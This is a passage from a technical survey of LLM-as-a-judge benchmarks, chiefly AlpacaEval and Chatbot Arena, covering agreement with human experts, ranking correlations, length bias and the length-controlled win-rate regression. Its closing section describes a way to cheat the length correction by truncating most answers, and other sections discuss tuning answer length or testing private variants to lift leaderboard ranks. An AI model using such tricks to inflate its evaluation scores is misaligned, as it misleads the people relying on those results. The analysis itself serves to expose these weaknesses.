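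Suppose a panel has three experts and the procedure sets one of them, Anna, aside. On 100 items, the judge matches the other two better than Anna does on 22, Anna matches them better on 18, and they do equally well on 60. Ties count for both, so the judge is at least as good as Anna on 82% of items and Anna is at least as good as the judge on 78%. Because the judge costs less, the procedure subtracts an allowance, ε, from Anna's figure, and the judge beats her if its own figure is significantly higher than the result. The paper sets ε at 20 points for experts, 15 for trained annotators and 10 for crowd workers. Anna's figure drops to 58%, and the judge's 82% is well above that, so it beats her. The procedure repeats this for the other two experts and corrects for the number of comparisons. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the panel.

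The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more. A judge can therefore be noticeably worse than an expert and still pass, but it can also fail when its deficit is within the allowance. If Anna had done better on 30 of 100 items and the judge on 18, the judge would be 12 points behind, but the standard error would be about 7 points, too large to rule out a deficit of more than 20. Failing means only that the evidence does not justify replacing the expert with the judge.

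The paper applied the test to the votes of three MT-Bench experts on 120 comparisons, with ties kept as a third option. None of six models from 2024 beat even one expert. GPT-4o, the best of them, matched the majority vote on 68% of the comparisons and was at least as good as a randomly chosen expert on 77%. Zheng and colleagues had used votes from the same collection to argue that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The two results are compatible because each expert had labelled only about 82 of the comparisons, and with so few, the test can easily fail to show that a judge is roughly as good as a person on average.

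The test also shows that a judge can replace people on some parts of a task but not others. Four experts rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, and two of the six models tested as judges could replace them overall. All six judged sensitivity well, but none passed on four of the ten aspects. On images of possible melanomas, the models could replace trained annotators for judging colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Szymanski and colleagues reported similar variation between aspects, but they had only about ten items for each aspect, so the variation could be due to chance alone.

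In every version of this approach, the judge that always predicts the panel's majority scores highest by construction, so a pass is meaningful only to the extent that the panel is expert.

### Results with newer judges

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to data in which different people labelled different items, as in most preference collections. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares the two panels' chance-corrected agreement over many resamples. The judge passes if it adds no more than 10% to the panel's disagreement, with allowance for sampling error. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with each judge's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, while the two GPT-5.6 models passed on about half of the 17 they could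 be tested on.

MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between model answers, is the dataset most like AlpacaEval's task. Agreement among three people on it was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised agreement to 0.33, while swapping in either GPT-5.6 model lowered it to 0.24. Agreement on SummEval, in which experts rate summaries, changed similarly, from 0.60 among people alone to 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 or less with the GPT-5.6 models. Some recent models can therefore strengthen a human panel, but not all do.

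Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random starts to pass once agreement falls below 0.1. AlpacaFarm's crowd workers would be only slightly above 0.2. If two of them agree about 62% of the time, as the simple model of their votes implies, their agreement beyond chance is about 0.24.

Two small judges that can run on a developer's own computer agreed only weakly with human annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026). The paper compared Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with nine annotators, whose expertise it does not describe. GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, wrote 300 short answers, which the judges and annotators scored from 0 to 100. The correlation with the average human score was 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. On average, Llama scored the answers 23 points higher than the annotators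 did and Qwen scored them 10 points higher, although both judges almost always repeated the same score when asked again.

The nine annotators' scores had a high average correlation with one another, 0.97, compared with 0.74 for the three experts who rated SummEval's summaries. Perhaps the annotators agreed because most of GPT-2's answers were plainly good or bad, but that would make the judges' poor results even more concerning. Both judges date from 2024 and are far smaller than the models usually used for this work, so the study gives reason to be wary of small local judges but is weak evidence about the best ones.

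### Comparing figures across studies

Putting the main results on a common scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, shows how little a single percentage reveals. The judge is GPT-4 in every row except the last, which uses GPT-4.1. The *PRBench* figures are the published kappas. The others assume that random choice would agree a third of the time when ties are included and half the time when they are not.

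| Study | Items | Judge and experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, ties kept | 1,343 votes | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Zheng and colleagues, ties dropped | 859 votes | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Zeng and colleagues, natural | 100 pairs | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Zeng and colleagues, adversarial | 319 pairs | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Szymanski and colleagues, dietetics | 25 prompts | 0.28 | 0.50 |
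| Szymanski and colleagues, mental health | 25 prompts | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| *PRBench*, with a rubric | 101 tasks | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The rows are not comparable even after correcting for chance. The first two use the same judge, experts and questions, yet dropping the ties raises the judge's chance-corrected agreement from 0.49 to 0.70, because the ties were mostly hard cases. LLMBar made a similar selection by removing natural pairs that had no objectively better answer. A rubric raises the figures in both columns because it makes the experts more consistent and gives the judge the same criteria.

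Comparing the two columns within a row is safer, since both figures come from the same kind of material. The judge does about as well as an expert on MT-Bench, on LLMBar's natural pairs (where the human figure rests on only 20 pairs) and with *PRBench*'s rubric. It does clearly worse than an expert on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, and probably worse in dietetics and mental health. In both cases, the worse answer can look good to a reader who doesn't check it against the instruction or professional knowledge. AlpacaEval's prompts are mostly simple and general, which favours the judge, but as the competing models write better, a larger share of their mistakes will be hard to spot without such checks.

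## Agreement between automatic and human rankings of models

An automatic judge that disagrees with crowd workers on 30% of pairs can still rank models in nearly the same order as people would. AlpacaEval's published correlations with human rankings are high, between 0.94 and 0.98, but it is easy to read too much into them because they come from sets of models ranging from very weak to very strong.

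### Three measures of ranking agreement

Suppose people and a judge each compare five models with the same reference model and arrive at these win rates:

| Model | Human win rate | Automatic win rate | Human rank | Automatic rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 60% | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 40% | 30% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 20% | 20% | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson correlation uses the win rates themselves. For each model, it multiplies the distance from the average human win rate by the distance from the average automatic one. It then divides the sum of these products by the largest value the sum could have, given how spread out the two sets of win rates are. Both averages here are 50%, so the correlation is:

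(30×40 + 10×0 + 0×10 + 10×20 + 30×30) / √(2000 × 3000) = 0.94

The Spearman correlation uses only the ranks. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)). Models B and C each differ by one place between the two rankings, which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

Some studies use a third measure, Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models both rankings put in the same order. The two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. The same two rankings can therefore have a tau of 0.80 and a Spearman correlation of 0.90.

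### The published correlations

AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al.) reported the earliest figure, a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the win rates that its simulated annotators and crowd workers gave to a range of systems. The published results give both win rates for ten systems. The two rankings differ only by two swaps of neighbouring systems, which gives a correlation of 1 − 24/990 = 0.976.

Excluding the four systems that the team had not trained lowers the correlation to 0.94. Those four included GPT-4, which came first in both rankings, and the base model LLaMA 7B, which came last in both. The correlation falls even though excluding them also removes one of the two swaps, because one swap among six models lowers it more than two swaps among ten.

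For version 1 of AlpacaEval, the developers compared the judge's win rates for 22 models with win rates from about 17,700 human labels, roughly one for each model on each prompt. The Pearson correlation was 0.94. According to the PyPI documentation, comparing win rates is arguably a better way to choose a judge than measuring item-level agreement, but it needs far more labels. Thirteen of the 22 models were trained with AlpacaFarm's own methods, so the set is less varied than one would expect from its size.

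The best-known comparison is between AlpacaEval 2 and Chatbot Arena. Over 38 models, Dubois and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.94 for the plain win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled one. These correlations imply that the typical (root-mean-square) error in a model's rank fell from 3.8 places to 2.2. The improvement is useful, but a bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. They also tried two other ways of handling length, which reached 0.95 and 0.96. Because they used correlation with the Arena as one criterion for comparing the methods, the 0.98 probably overstates the agreement a little.

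### Why the order can survive many wrong verdicts

Imagine a judge that gets 30% of its verdicts wrong, completely at random. One model truly wins 60% of its comparisons with the reference model, and another truly wins 40%. The first model keeps 70% of its real wins and picks up 30% of its real losses:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%

The same calculation gives the second model a score of 46%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8, or 40% of its true size. The number of prompts needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the difference between these models takes about six times as many prompts (1/0.4²) with this judge as with one that makes no mistakes.

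Human annotators also make mistakes, so automatic evaluators compare less badly with them. In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 had a win rate of 79.0% with simulated annotators and 69.8% with crowd workers. Random errors pull a high win rate down towards 50%, so noisier human labels could explain the difference, although the simulated annotators may also have had a stronger preference for GPT-4's answers.

The order of two models can change when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose the better model writes short answers, and the judge misses 30% of its real wins but only 10% of its real losses. The other model writes long answers, and the judge misses more of its real losses than its real wins.

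| | True win rate | Wrong verdicts | Automatic win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 60% | 22% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 46% |
| Long answers | 40% | 22% | 0.9 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 54% |

This judge is right on 78% of pairs, compared with 70% for the judge that errs at random, yet it ranks the two models in the wrong order. Using more prompts would only make the wrong order look more certain.

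Something similar shows up among real judges. The documentation on PyPI lists the following results for the crowd workers' labels:

| Who or what chooses | Agreement with the majority | Spearman correlation over nine models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1 judge) | 69.2% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, scoring each answer from 1 to 10 | 65.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude (2023) | 65.3% | 0.93 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | 0.27 |
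| ChatGPT (2023) | 57.3% | 0.72 |

ChatGPT agrees with the crowd workers on fewer pairs than a rule that always picks the longer answer, but it ranks the models far better. Its verdicts are erratic, but much of that variation averages out, whereas the length rule favours the same long-winded models on every prompt. The developers rightly warn against relying on correlations over only nine models. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the correlation by 0.017, so the difference between 0.97 and 0.98 amounts to one swap.

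### PPO and ChatGPT in AlpacaFarm

One of AlpacaFarm's two swaps looks like an error that depends on the model. It involves ChatGPT and a small model the team trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method.

| | Simulated annotators | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO model | 46.8% | 55.1% |

The crowd workers preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. The simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT by 14.6 points. The two results differ by almost 17 points, about five times the standard error of that difference, which is too much for chance alone to explain.

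But the two PPO figures are for different models. Dubois and colleagues trained one PPO model on simulated preferences for the simulated column and another on crowd workers' preferences for the human column. When crowd workers judged the best model trained in simulation, it won 43% of its comparisons, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT. People and the simulated annotators rank those models in the same order.

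Some evidence suggests that automatic judges also underrate the PPO model trained on human preferences. AlpacaEval's version 1 judge gave it a win rate of 41.2%, against 55.1% from crowd workers. These figures aren't directly comparable either, because AlpacaEval's looser length limit probably made the reference model harder to beat. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT was told to keep its answers short, which would also have lost it votes from workers who liked long ones.

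AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 therefore tests the whole procedure, including training. It supports the claim that a team can choose a training method in simulation and expect the choice to agree with human judgments. It is weaker evidence about the judge alone, because for several of the ten points the simulated and human scores are for different models.

The other swap does concern the same two models, one trained on 10,000 example answers and the other on 52,000. Crowd workers preferred the 10,000-example model by 3.6 points, while the simulated annotators preferred the 52,000-example model by 2.5. Each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

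### Close rivals

If models A and E drop out of the five-model example, the judge's only mistake is still the swap of B and C, but the Spearman correlation falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and Kendall's tau falls from 0.80 to 0.33. The judge is no worse than before. Both correlations were higher with A and E included because those two models were easy to place.

AlpacaEval's correlation with human rankings also fell when only top models were compared. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) found a Spearman correlation of 0.908 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's ranking for 20 of the Arena's top models, compared with 0.98 over 38 models. That corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 places, only slightly more than the 2.2 places over the longer list. Auto-Arena, a benchmark in which models compete with one another, reports nearly the same correlation for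 length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.903, on its own selection of models.

Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, studied this effect across more than 40 benchmarks. Benchmarks agreed consistently less on groups of neighbouring models in the ranking than on groups chosen at random. Agreement also fell as they narrowed the comparison to the top models, and they remark that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. When they compared only a handful of models, agreement depended heavily on which ones they picked, with a standard deviation in tau of up to 0.25.

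Across 20 randomly chosen models, version 2 of AlpacaEval had a Kendall's tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena, meaning that the two ranked 91% of model pairs in the same order. Its tau with MT-Bench was only 0.57. Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench are both supposed to measure general quality, so a developer could call AlpacaEval well or poorly validated depending on which one they compared it with. Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several reference benchmarks, using at least ten models, and reporting agreement separately for groups of closely ranked models.

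Low agreement on the order of closely ranked models may mean that the benchmark favours the wrong models, or that it is too noisy to separate them. A correlation doesn't distinguish between these causes, and it treats a confident mistake like a near-tie. LMSYS proposed a stricter score, which uses only pairs of models that Chatbot Arena can separate with 95% confidence. For each pair, a benchmark scores 1 if it confidently gives the same order, −1 if it confidently gives the reverse order, and 0 if it can't separate the two models. The final score is the average over the pairs.

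| Benchmark | Spearman correlation | Score with confidence | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.913 | 26.1% | 0.09 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.908 | 81.2% | 0.11 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.941 | 89.1% | 0.07 |

MT-Bench and AlpacaEval look equally good by Spearman correlation, but MT-Bench can confidently separate few of the models. For the last column, LMSYS treated each benchmark's scores as a forecast of which model the Arena would place higher. The error is the average squared distance between the forecast probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. AlpacaEval has the largest error because it is more often confident and wrong. Arena-Hard did slightly better than a random sample of 20,000 human votes, which scored 0.08.

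Arena-Hard had an advantage over AlpacaEval because LMSYS built it from prompts that Arena visitors had typed, then tested it against those visitors' votes. AlpacaEval's prompts come from elsewhere. The result also depended on the judge. With Claude 3 Opus in place of GPT-4 Turbo, Arena-Hard's Spearman correlation fell to 0.77 and its score with confidence to 66.7%.

### Recent judges on strong models

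A good test for current use would compare recent judges' verdicts with human votes on the same answers from strong models. Han and Kim (2026) came close to this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They took 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine systems from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had five judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, counting conflicting verdicts as ties.

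| Judge | Agreement with the vote (kappa) | Kendall's tau with the human ranking | Pairs of systems in a different order, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 before collecting the verdicts, but the result was 0.67. They based the prediction on earlier work such as *JuStRank* (Gera and colleagues, 2025), which compared the rankings from 48 judges and judge set-ups with a human leaderboard and found that how well a judge evaluates single answers can differ from how well it ranks systems. The top two rows fit this finding, since they combine weak agreement on single battles with a nearly correct ranking, but the other three show that a developer can't count on that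 combination.

Some judges' errors depended on which systems they were comparing, so noise and too few prompts don't explain the spread. Han and Kim drew repeated samples of the battles for the 23 pairs of systems between which voters had a clear preference. With 25 verdicts per pair, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably reproduced the voters' preference on 22 pairs. Eight of the pairs needed 50 or more human votes, so these two judges were less noisy than individual voters. With samples of up to 100 verdicts, Opus never reliably matched the voters' preference on eight pairs, and Luna never did on 16. Opus and Sonnet also both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters ranked it seventh.

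That doesn't make Opus a worse judge of quality than Haiku. It may give correctness more weight than visitors do, but the study could not check this. Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, which may explain some of its poor result. Tau is also imprecise with only nine systems. Random errors could have produced any of the five values, and only the analysis of individual systems showed that the errors were systematic.

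Other work on Arena data has reached similar conclusions. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that uncorrected verdicts from GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave biased win rates, which could change the ranking. In *Decentralized Arena* (2025), Llama 3 70B ranked itself first and a closely related model second when it was the only judge.

### Chatbot Arena as the yardstick

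All of these comparisons except the early ones with crowd workers use Chatbot Arena's ranking as the human ranking. Dubois and colleagues call it a "silver standard" because its votes probably contain biases too. It is still the largest public source of human comparisons. The site, now called Arena, reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in June 2026.

The voters are self-selected visitors who judge answers to their own questions. This is an advantage over crowd work, since people know what they wanted from their own questions. But single votes are very noisy, or at least very different from what model judges choose. In an analysis by the site's team, which Han and Kim summarise, twelve models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Random carelessness would average out over thousands of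 votes per model, but a taste that most visitors share would still affect the ranking.

Length and formatting may influence both human voters and automatic judges. Since 2024, Chatbot Arena has offered a style-controlled ranking, which adjusts for the length of answers and their use of headings, lists and bold text. A benchmark can therefore correlate differently with the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, even though both come from the same votes. AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 predates the adjustment, so it measures agreement with a ranking that still reflected voters' preference for length. Adjusting AlpacaEval's score for length nevertheless brought it closer to that ranking, which suggests that the judge favoured long answers more than the voters did.

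Style control doesn't make the votes more accurate. In July 2026, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, which suggests that its operators don't consider votes alone sufficient.

A more serious dispute concerns how models get onto the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million battles and argued that the site let some companies, notably Meta, Google and OpenAI, test dozens of variants in private and publish only the best result. It also found that proprietary models appeared in battles more often than open ones, which gave their makers more data on what visitors like. In its simulations, testing ten variants could raise a model's rating by about 100 points, and a lead of that size on the site's scale means winning about 64% of decisive votes.

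Luck would explain little of a 100-point gain. If ten variants were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 15 points too high on average. The rest of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Choosing among variants that differ in this way is partly ordinary product development and partly tuning to the taste of one site's visitors, and the rating doesn't show how much of the gain comes from each.

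Arena replied that some of the paper's claims had no evidence. It said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this improves the site for users, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of the best models. This explains the unequal number of battles, but those laboratories still have an advantage because they get more data.

The dispute over the Arena's ranking hardly affects AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation with it. Moving one model up three places in a list of 38 changes the Spearman correlation by about 0.001. In a list of nine strong models, the same move changes it by 0.1. Anyone who validates a judge on a few leading models from the large companies is also relying on the most disputed part of the Arena's ranking.

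### Successors that learn from votes

The correlations reported for newer automatic rankings are as high as AlpacaEval's and cover more recent models. *Decentralized Arena* replaces the single judge with a large group of models that judge one another. Its 2026 version reports a correlation of up to 0.97 with human judgements across 66 models.

In July 2026, Arena launched AutoEval, which gives new models a provisional rating before enough people have voted. Its judge is a reward model, trained on millions of the site's votes to score each answer. To test it, Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation between its ratings and the models' eventual human ratings was above 0.98. The company also says that the reward model predicts individual votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.

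Testing on later models is a strong design because the reward model can't have been trained on votes about their answers. But it was trained on votes by Arena visitors and is tested on prompts from the same site, so it will reproduce any preference those visitors have for confident or well-formatted answers. Such training should produce a high correlation with the Arena, but that correlation is weaker evidence of agreement with experts or with a particular company's users.

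AutoEval's results for pairs of models are more informative than its correlation. In pairs drawn from more than 40 test models, it picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 rating points, and every time when the gap exceeded 15. When the gap was less than 5 points, the human votes could not determine which model was better. Even a 15-point lead is small, since on the Arena's scale it means winning about 52% of decisive votes. A 5-point lead means winning fewer than 51%.

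## Experiments that change answer length, and the length correction

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, rewards length itself. They told the same model either to be as concise as possible while still answering the question, or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the answers with the usual reference answers.

| Tested model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
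|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points. Asking for detail also let Claude 2.1 overtake a stronger model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Claude 2.1 scored 24.4% with that request, while GPT-4 scored 15.8% with no instruction about length.

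The length-controlled win rate moved much less for GPT-4 Turbo, from 41.9% to 51.6%, and hardly at all for Mixtral. Dubois and colleagues report that the correction reduced the variation between the three versions of the prompt, across the six models, from 25% of the average score to 10%. But Claude 2.1's corrected score still moved by 12 points, compared with 15 for its raw score, and Alpaca 7B's corrected score rose by half, about the same proportion as its raw score. Some of this movement may be legitimate, since a model told to be brief can leave out something the user needed.

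### The regression

The correction uses a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For tested model *m*, reference model *r* and prompt *x*, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer is:

P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θᵣ) + φ × tanh((Lₘ − Lᵣ)/*s*) + (ψₘ − ψᵣ) × γₓ]

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), turns any number *z* into a probability. The number in the square brackets is the log-odds of a win. Zero means a 50% chance of winning, and a positive number means a higher chance.

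The model term, θₘ − θᵣ, is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model. In the length term, Lₘ and Lᵣ are the lengths of the two answers, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and φ is how strongly length is linked to the judge's verdicts. The last term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty, where γₓ is the difficulty of prompt *x* against the reference model and ψₘ − ψᵣ is how much the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. Coding prompts, for example, are harder if the reference model is unusually good at coding.

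Suppose two models are evenly matched, so that the model and prompt terms are both zero, but the tested model writes longer answers and the length term adds 0.4. Its raw win rate is then:

logistic(0.4) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)) = 0.60, or 60%

Setting the length term to zero lowers the win rate from logistic(0.4), about 60%, to logistic(0), which is 50%. The same length term of 0.4 would raise a 20% win rate to only 27%, so the number of points the correction subtracts depends on the model's win rate.

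The tanh function flattens towards 1 for large positive numbers and −1 for large negative ones. If φ is 0.525, an answer one standard deviation longer than the reference answer gains 0.40 in log-odds. At two standard deviations the gain is 0.51, and at three it is 0.52. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns. It also preserves two useful properties of a win rate, since the reference model still scores 50% against itself and swapping the two models still turns 60% into 40%.

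The software first estimates the difficulty of each prompt with one regression across all the models on the leaderboard, fixing ψₘ − ψᵣ at 1. It then keeps those difficulties and fits the remaining three numbers (for the model, length and prompt terms) separately for each model, using that model's 805 verdicts. Every model is compared with the same reference model, so the reference's θ and ψ need no separate estimates. Because each model is fitted separately, a new entry doesn't change the scores already on the leaderboard.

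Finally, the software sets the length term to zero on every prompt and averages the predicted probabilities:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θᵣ) + (ψₘ − ψᵣ) × γₓ]

### Equal length as a causal question

Estimating the corrected score is a causal question because nobody observes the answers that the tested model would have written at the reference model's length. Length is a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the length of the answer, which in turn affects the verdict. Setting the length term to zero is meant to remove this indirect effect and leave the model's direct effect.

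The estimate assumes that, on a given prompt, nothing outside the regression affects both the length of an answer and its chance of winning. A model that writes more on subjects it knows well breaks this assumption, because the length term then includes the effect of the model's knowledge. The regression also applies the same φ to every prompt, although extra length probably helps a travel plan more than an answer that only needs to give a date.

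Length is also hard to separate from content. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in an answer. They pasted GPT-4 Turbo's answers three times in a row, tripling the length without adding information. The tripled answers won less than half of their comparisons with the originals, so length alone evidently did not raise the win rate.

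Hu and colleagues also had 25 people, all professionals or researchers in the technology industry, compare the answers GPT-4 Turbo gave under three instructions with the usual reference answers. The third instruction asked for an answer that was detailed, relevant and logical.

| Instruction | People | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
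| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

The raw win rate was within about five points of the human one each time, while the corrected one was up to 24 points away. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable, which goes too far because the human win rates include the effect of length and the corrected score is meant to remove it. But the results undermine the idea that the correction removes only the judge's error. The annotators liked detailed answers about as much as the judge did, and the correction erased the whole gain from an instruction that they thought improved the answers.

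Across different models, the correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's and Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Both results can hold, because asking one model for more detail usually produces more content, whereas differences in length between models may also come from habits formed in training. The crowd workers who judged AlpacaFarm's answers also preferred longer ones, but Lyu and colleagues' better-paced workers did not, so the right amount of correction also depends on whose preferences the developer wants to predict.

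### Models that always write long answers

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if a model sometimes writes long answers and sometimes short ones. This is the positivity assumption in causal inference. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) that AlpacaEval does not check whether it holds.

Suppose a model's answers are on average 2,000 characters longer than the reference answers, and the difference has a standard deviation of 500. The difference is then between two and six standard deviations on nearly every prompt, and its tanh is between 0.96 and 1. The length term is almost constant, like the model term, so the verdicts don't provide enough information to separate their effects. If the model wins half its comparisons, the regression could set both terms to zero, which gives a corrected score of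 50%. A model term of −0.5 and a length term of +0.5 could fit the data almost as well, but would give a corrected score of 38%.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected that this had happened to one of their own models, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on a stronger model's answers. Its answers grew by an average of 1,883 characters, and its corrected AlpacaEval score rose by 7.0 points. Its best gains on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, were 2.5 and 5.1 points. Another of their models, whose answers grew by 520 characters, gained only 5.1 points on AlpacaEval but 7.7 and 6.0 points on the two versions of MixEval-Hard.

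This suspicion is plausible, but they did not test it. MixEval-Hard and AlpacaEval measure different things, and a few very long answers among many ordinary ones could produce a high average length, in which case the assumption might hold. Another model's corrected score fell by 22 points after its answers grew by more than 12,000 characters, so great length did not guarantee a high score either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when its normal ones don't vary enough.

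In one case from Hu and colleagues' data, the error may go in the opposite direction. They told GPT-4 Turbo to keep its answers within set word ranges, then scored them against its ordinary answers, which average 364 words.

| Average words | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

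Across answer lengths from 146 to 708 words, the correction narrows the range of scores from 50 points to about 10. From 708 to 913 words, however, the raw score drops by 4 points and the corrected score by 18. The longest answers may well have been worse, but a drop that large looks like the result of estimating a length effect from answers that were almost all far longer than the reference.

Less extreme changes in length also move the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limit moved its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%. On the March 2024 leaderboard, six points separated sixth place from twelfth, so a developer could gain several places by searching for the best length. Part of that gain might reflect better answers, if very tight limits had forced the model to omit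 useful material.

### Rank changes in March 2024

When the length correction arrived, commercial models generally rose and open models tuned on preferences fell. These are some of the changes on the leaderboard of March 19, 2024, where the reference answers averaged 2,049 characters:

| Model | Average characters | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
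| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| Guanaco-13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

The two long-winded Mistral models lost less than five points each. They fell eight places mostly because models with short answers gained so much. Changes in rank near the bottom mean little, since Guanaco-13B fell 12 places by losing half a point.

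Preference tuning tends to make answers longer. It trains a model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and the preferred answer is often longer. Hu and colleagues found this pattern in most of the 14 public preference datasets they examined. They also tested ten scoring models used for such training on concise and detailed GPT-4 answers, and all ten scored the detailed ones higher on average.

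Dubois and colleagues consider the rank changes consistent with the idea that open models had exploited AlpacaEval's bias toward longer answers. But the changes don't show that anyone did so deliberately, since a developer who had never looked at AlpacaEval would also have got longer answers by training on the same preference data. They also don't show that preference tuning only made answers longer. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open model, before and after preference tuning. The largest version's answers grew from 184 to 267 words, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose by 8.3 points. When they matched the length of the reference answers to the model's, the gain was still 7.0 points. For the smallest version, matching lengths reduced the gain from 4.7 points to 3.2.

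### A guard against truncated answers

Correcting for length creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that beat the reference answer and were about the same length. The truncated answers would always lose and the intact ones would usually win. The regression would attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length.

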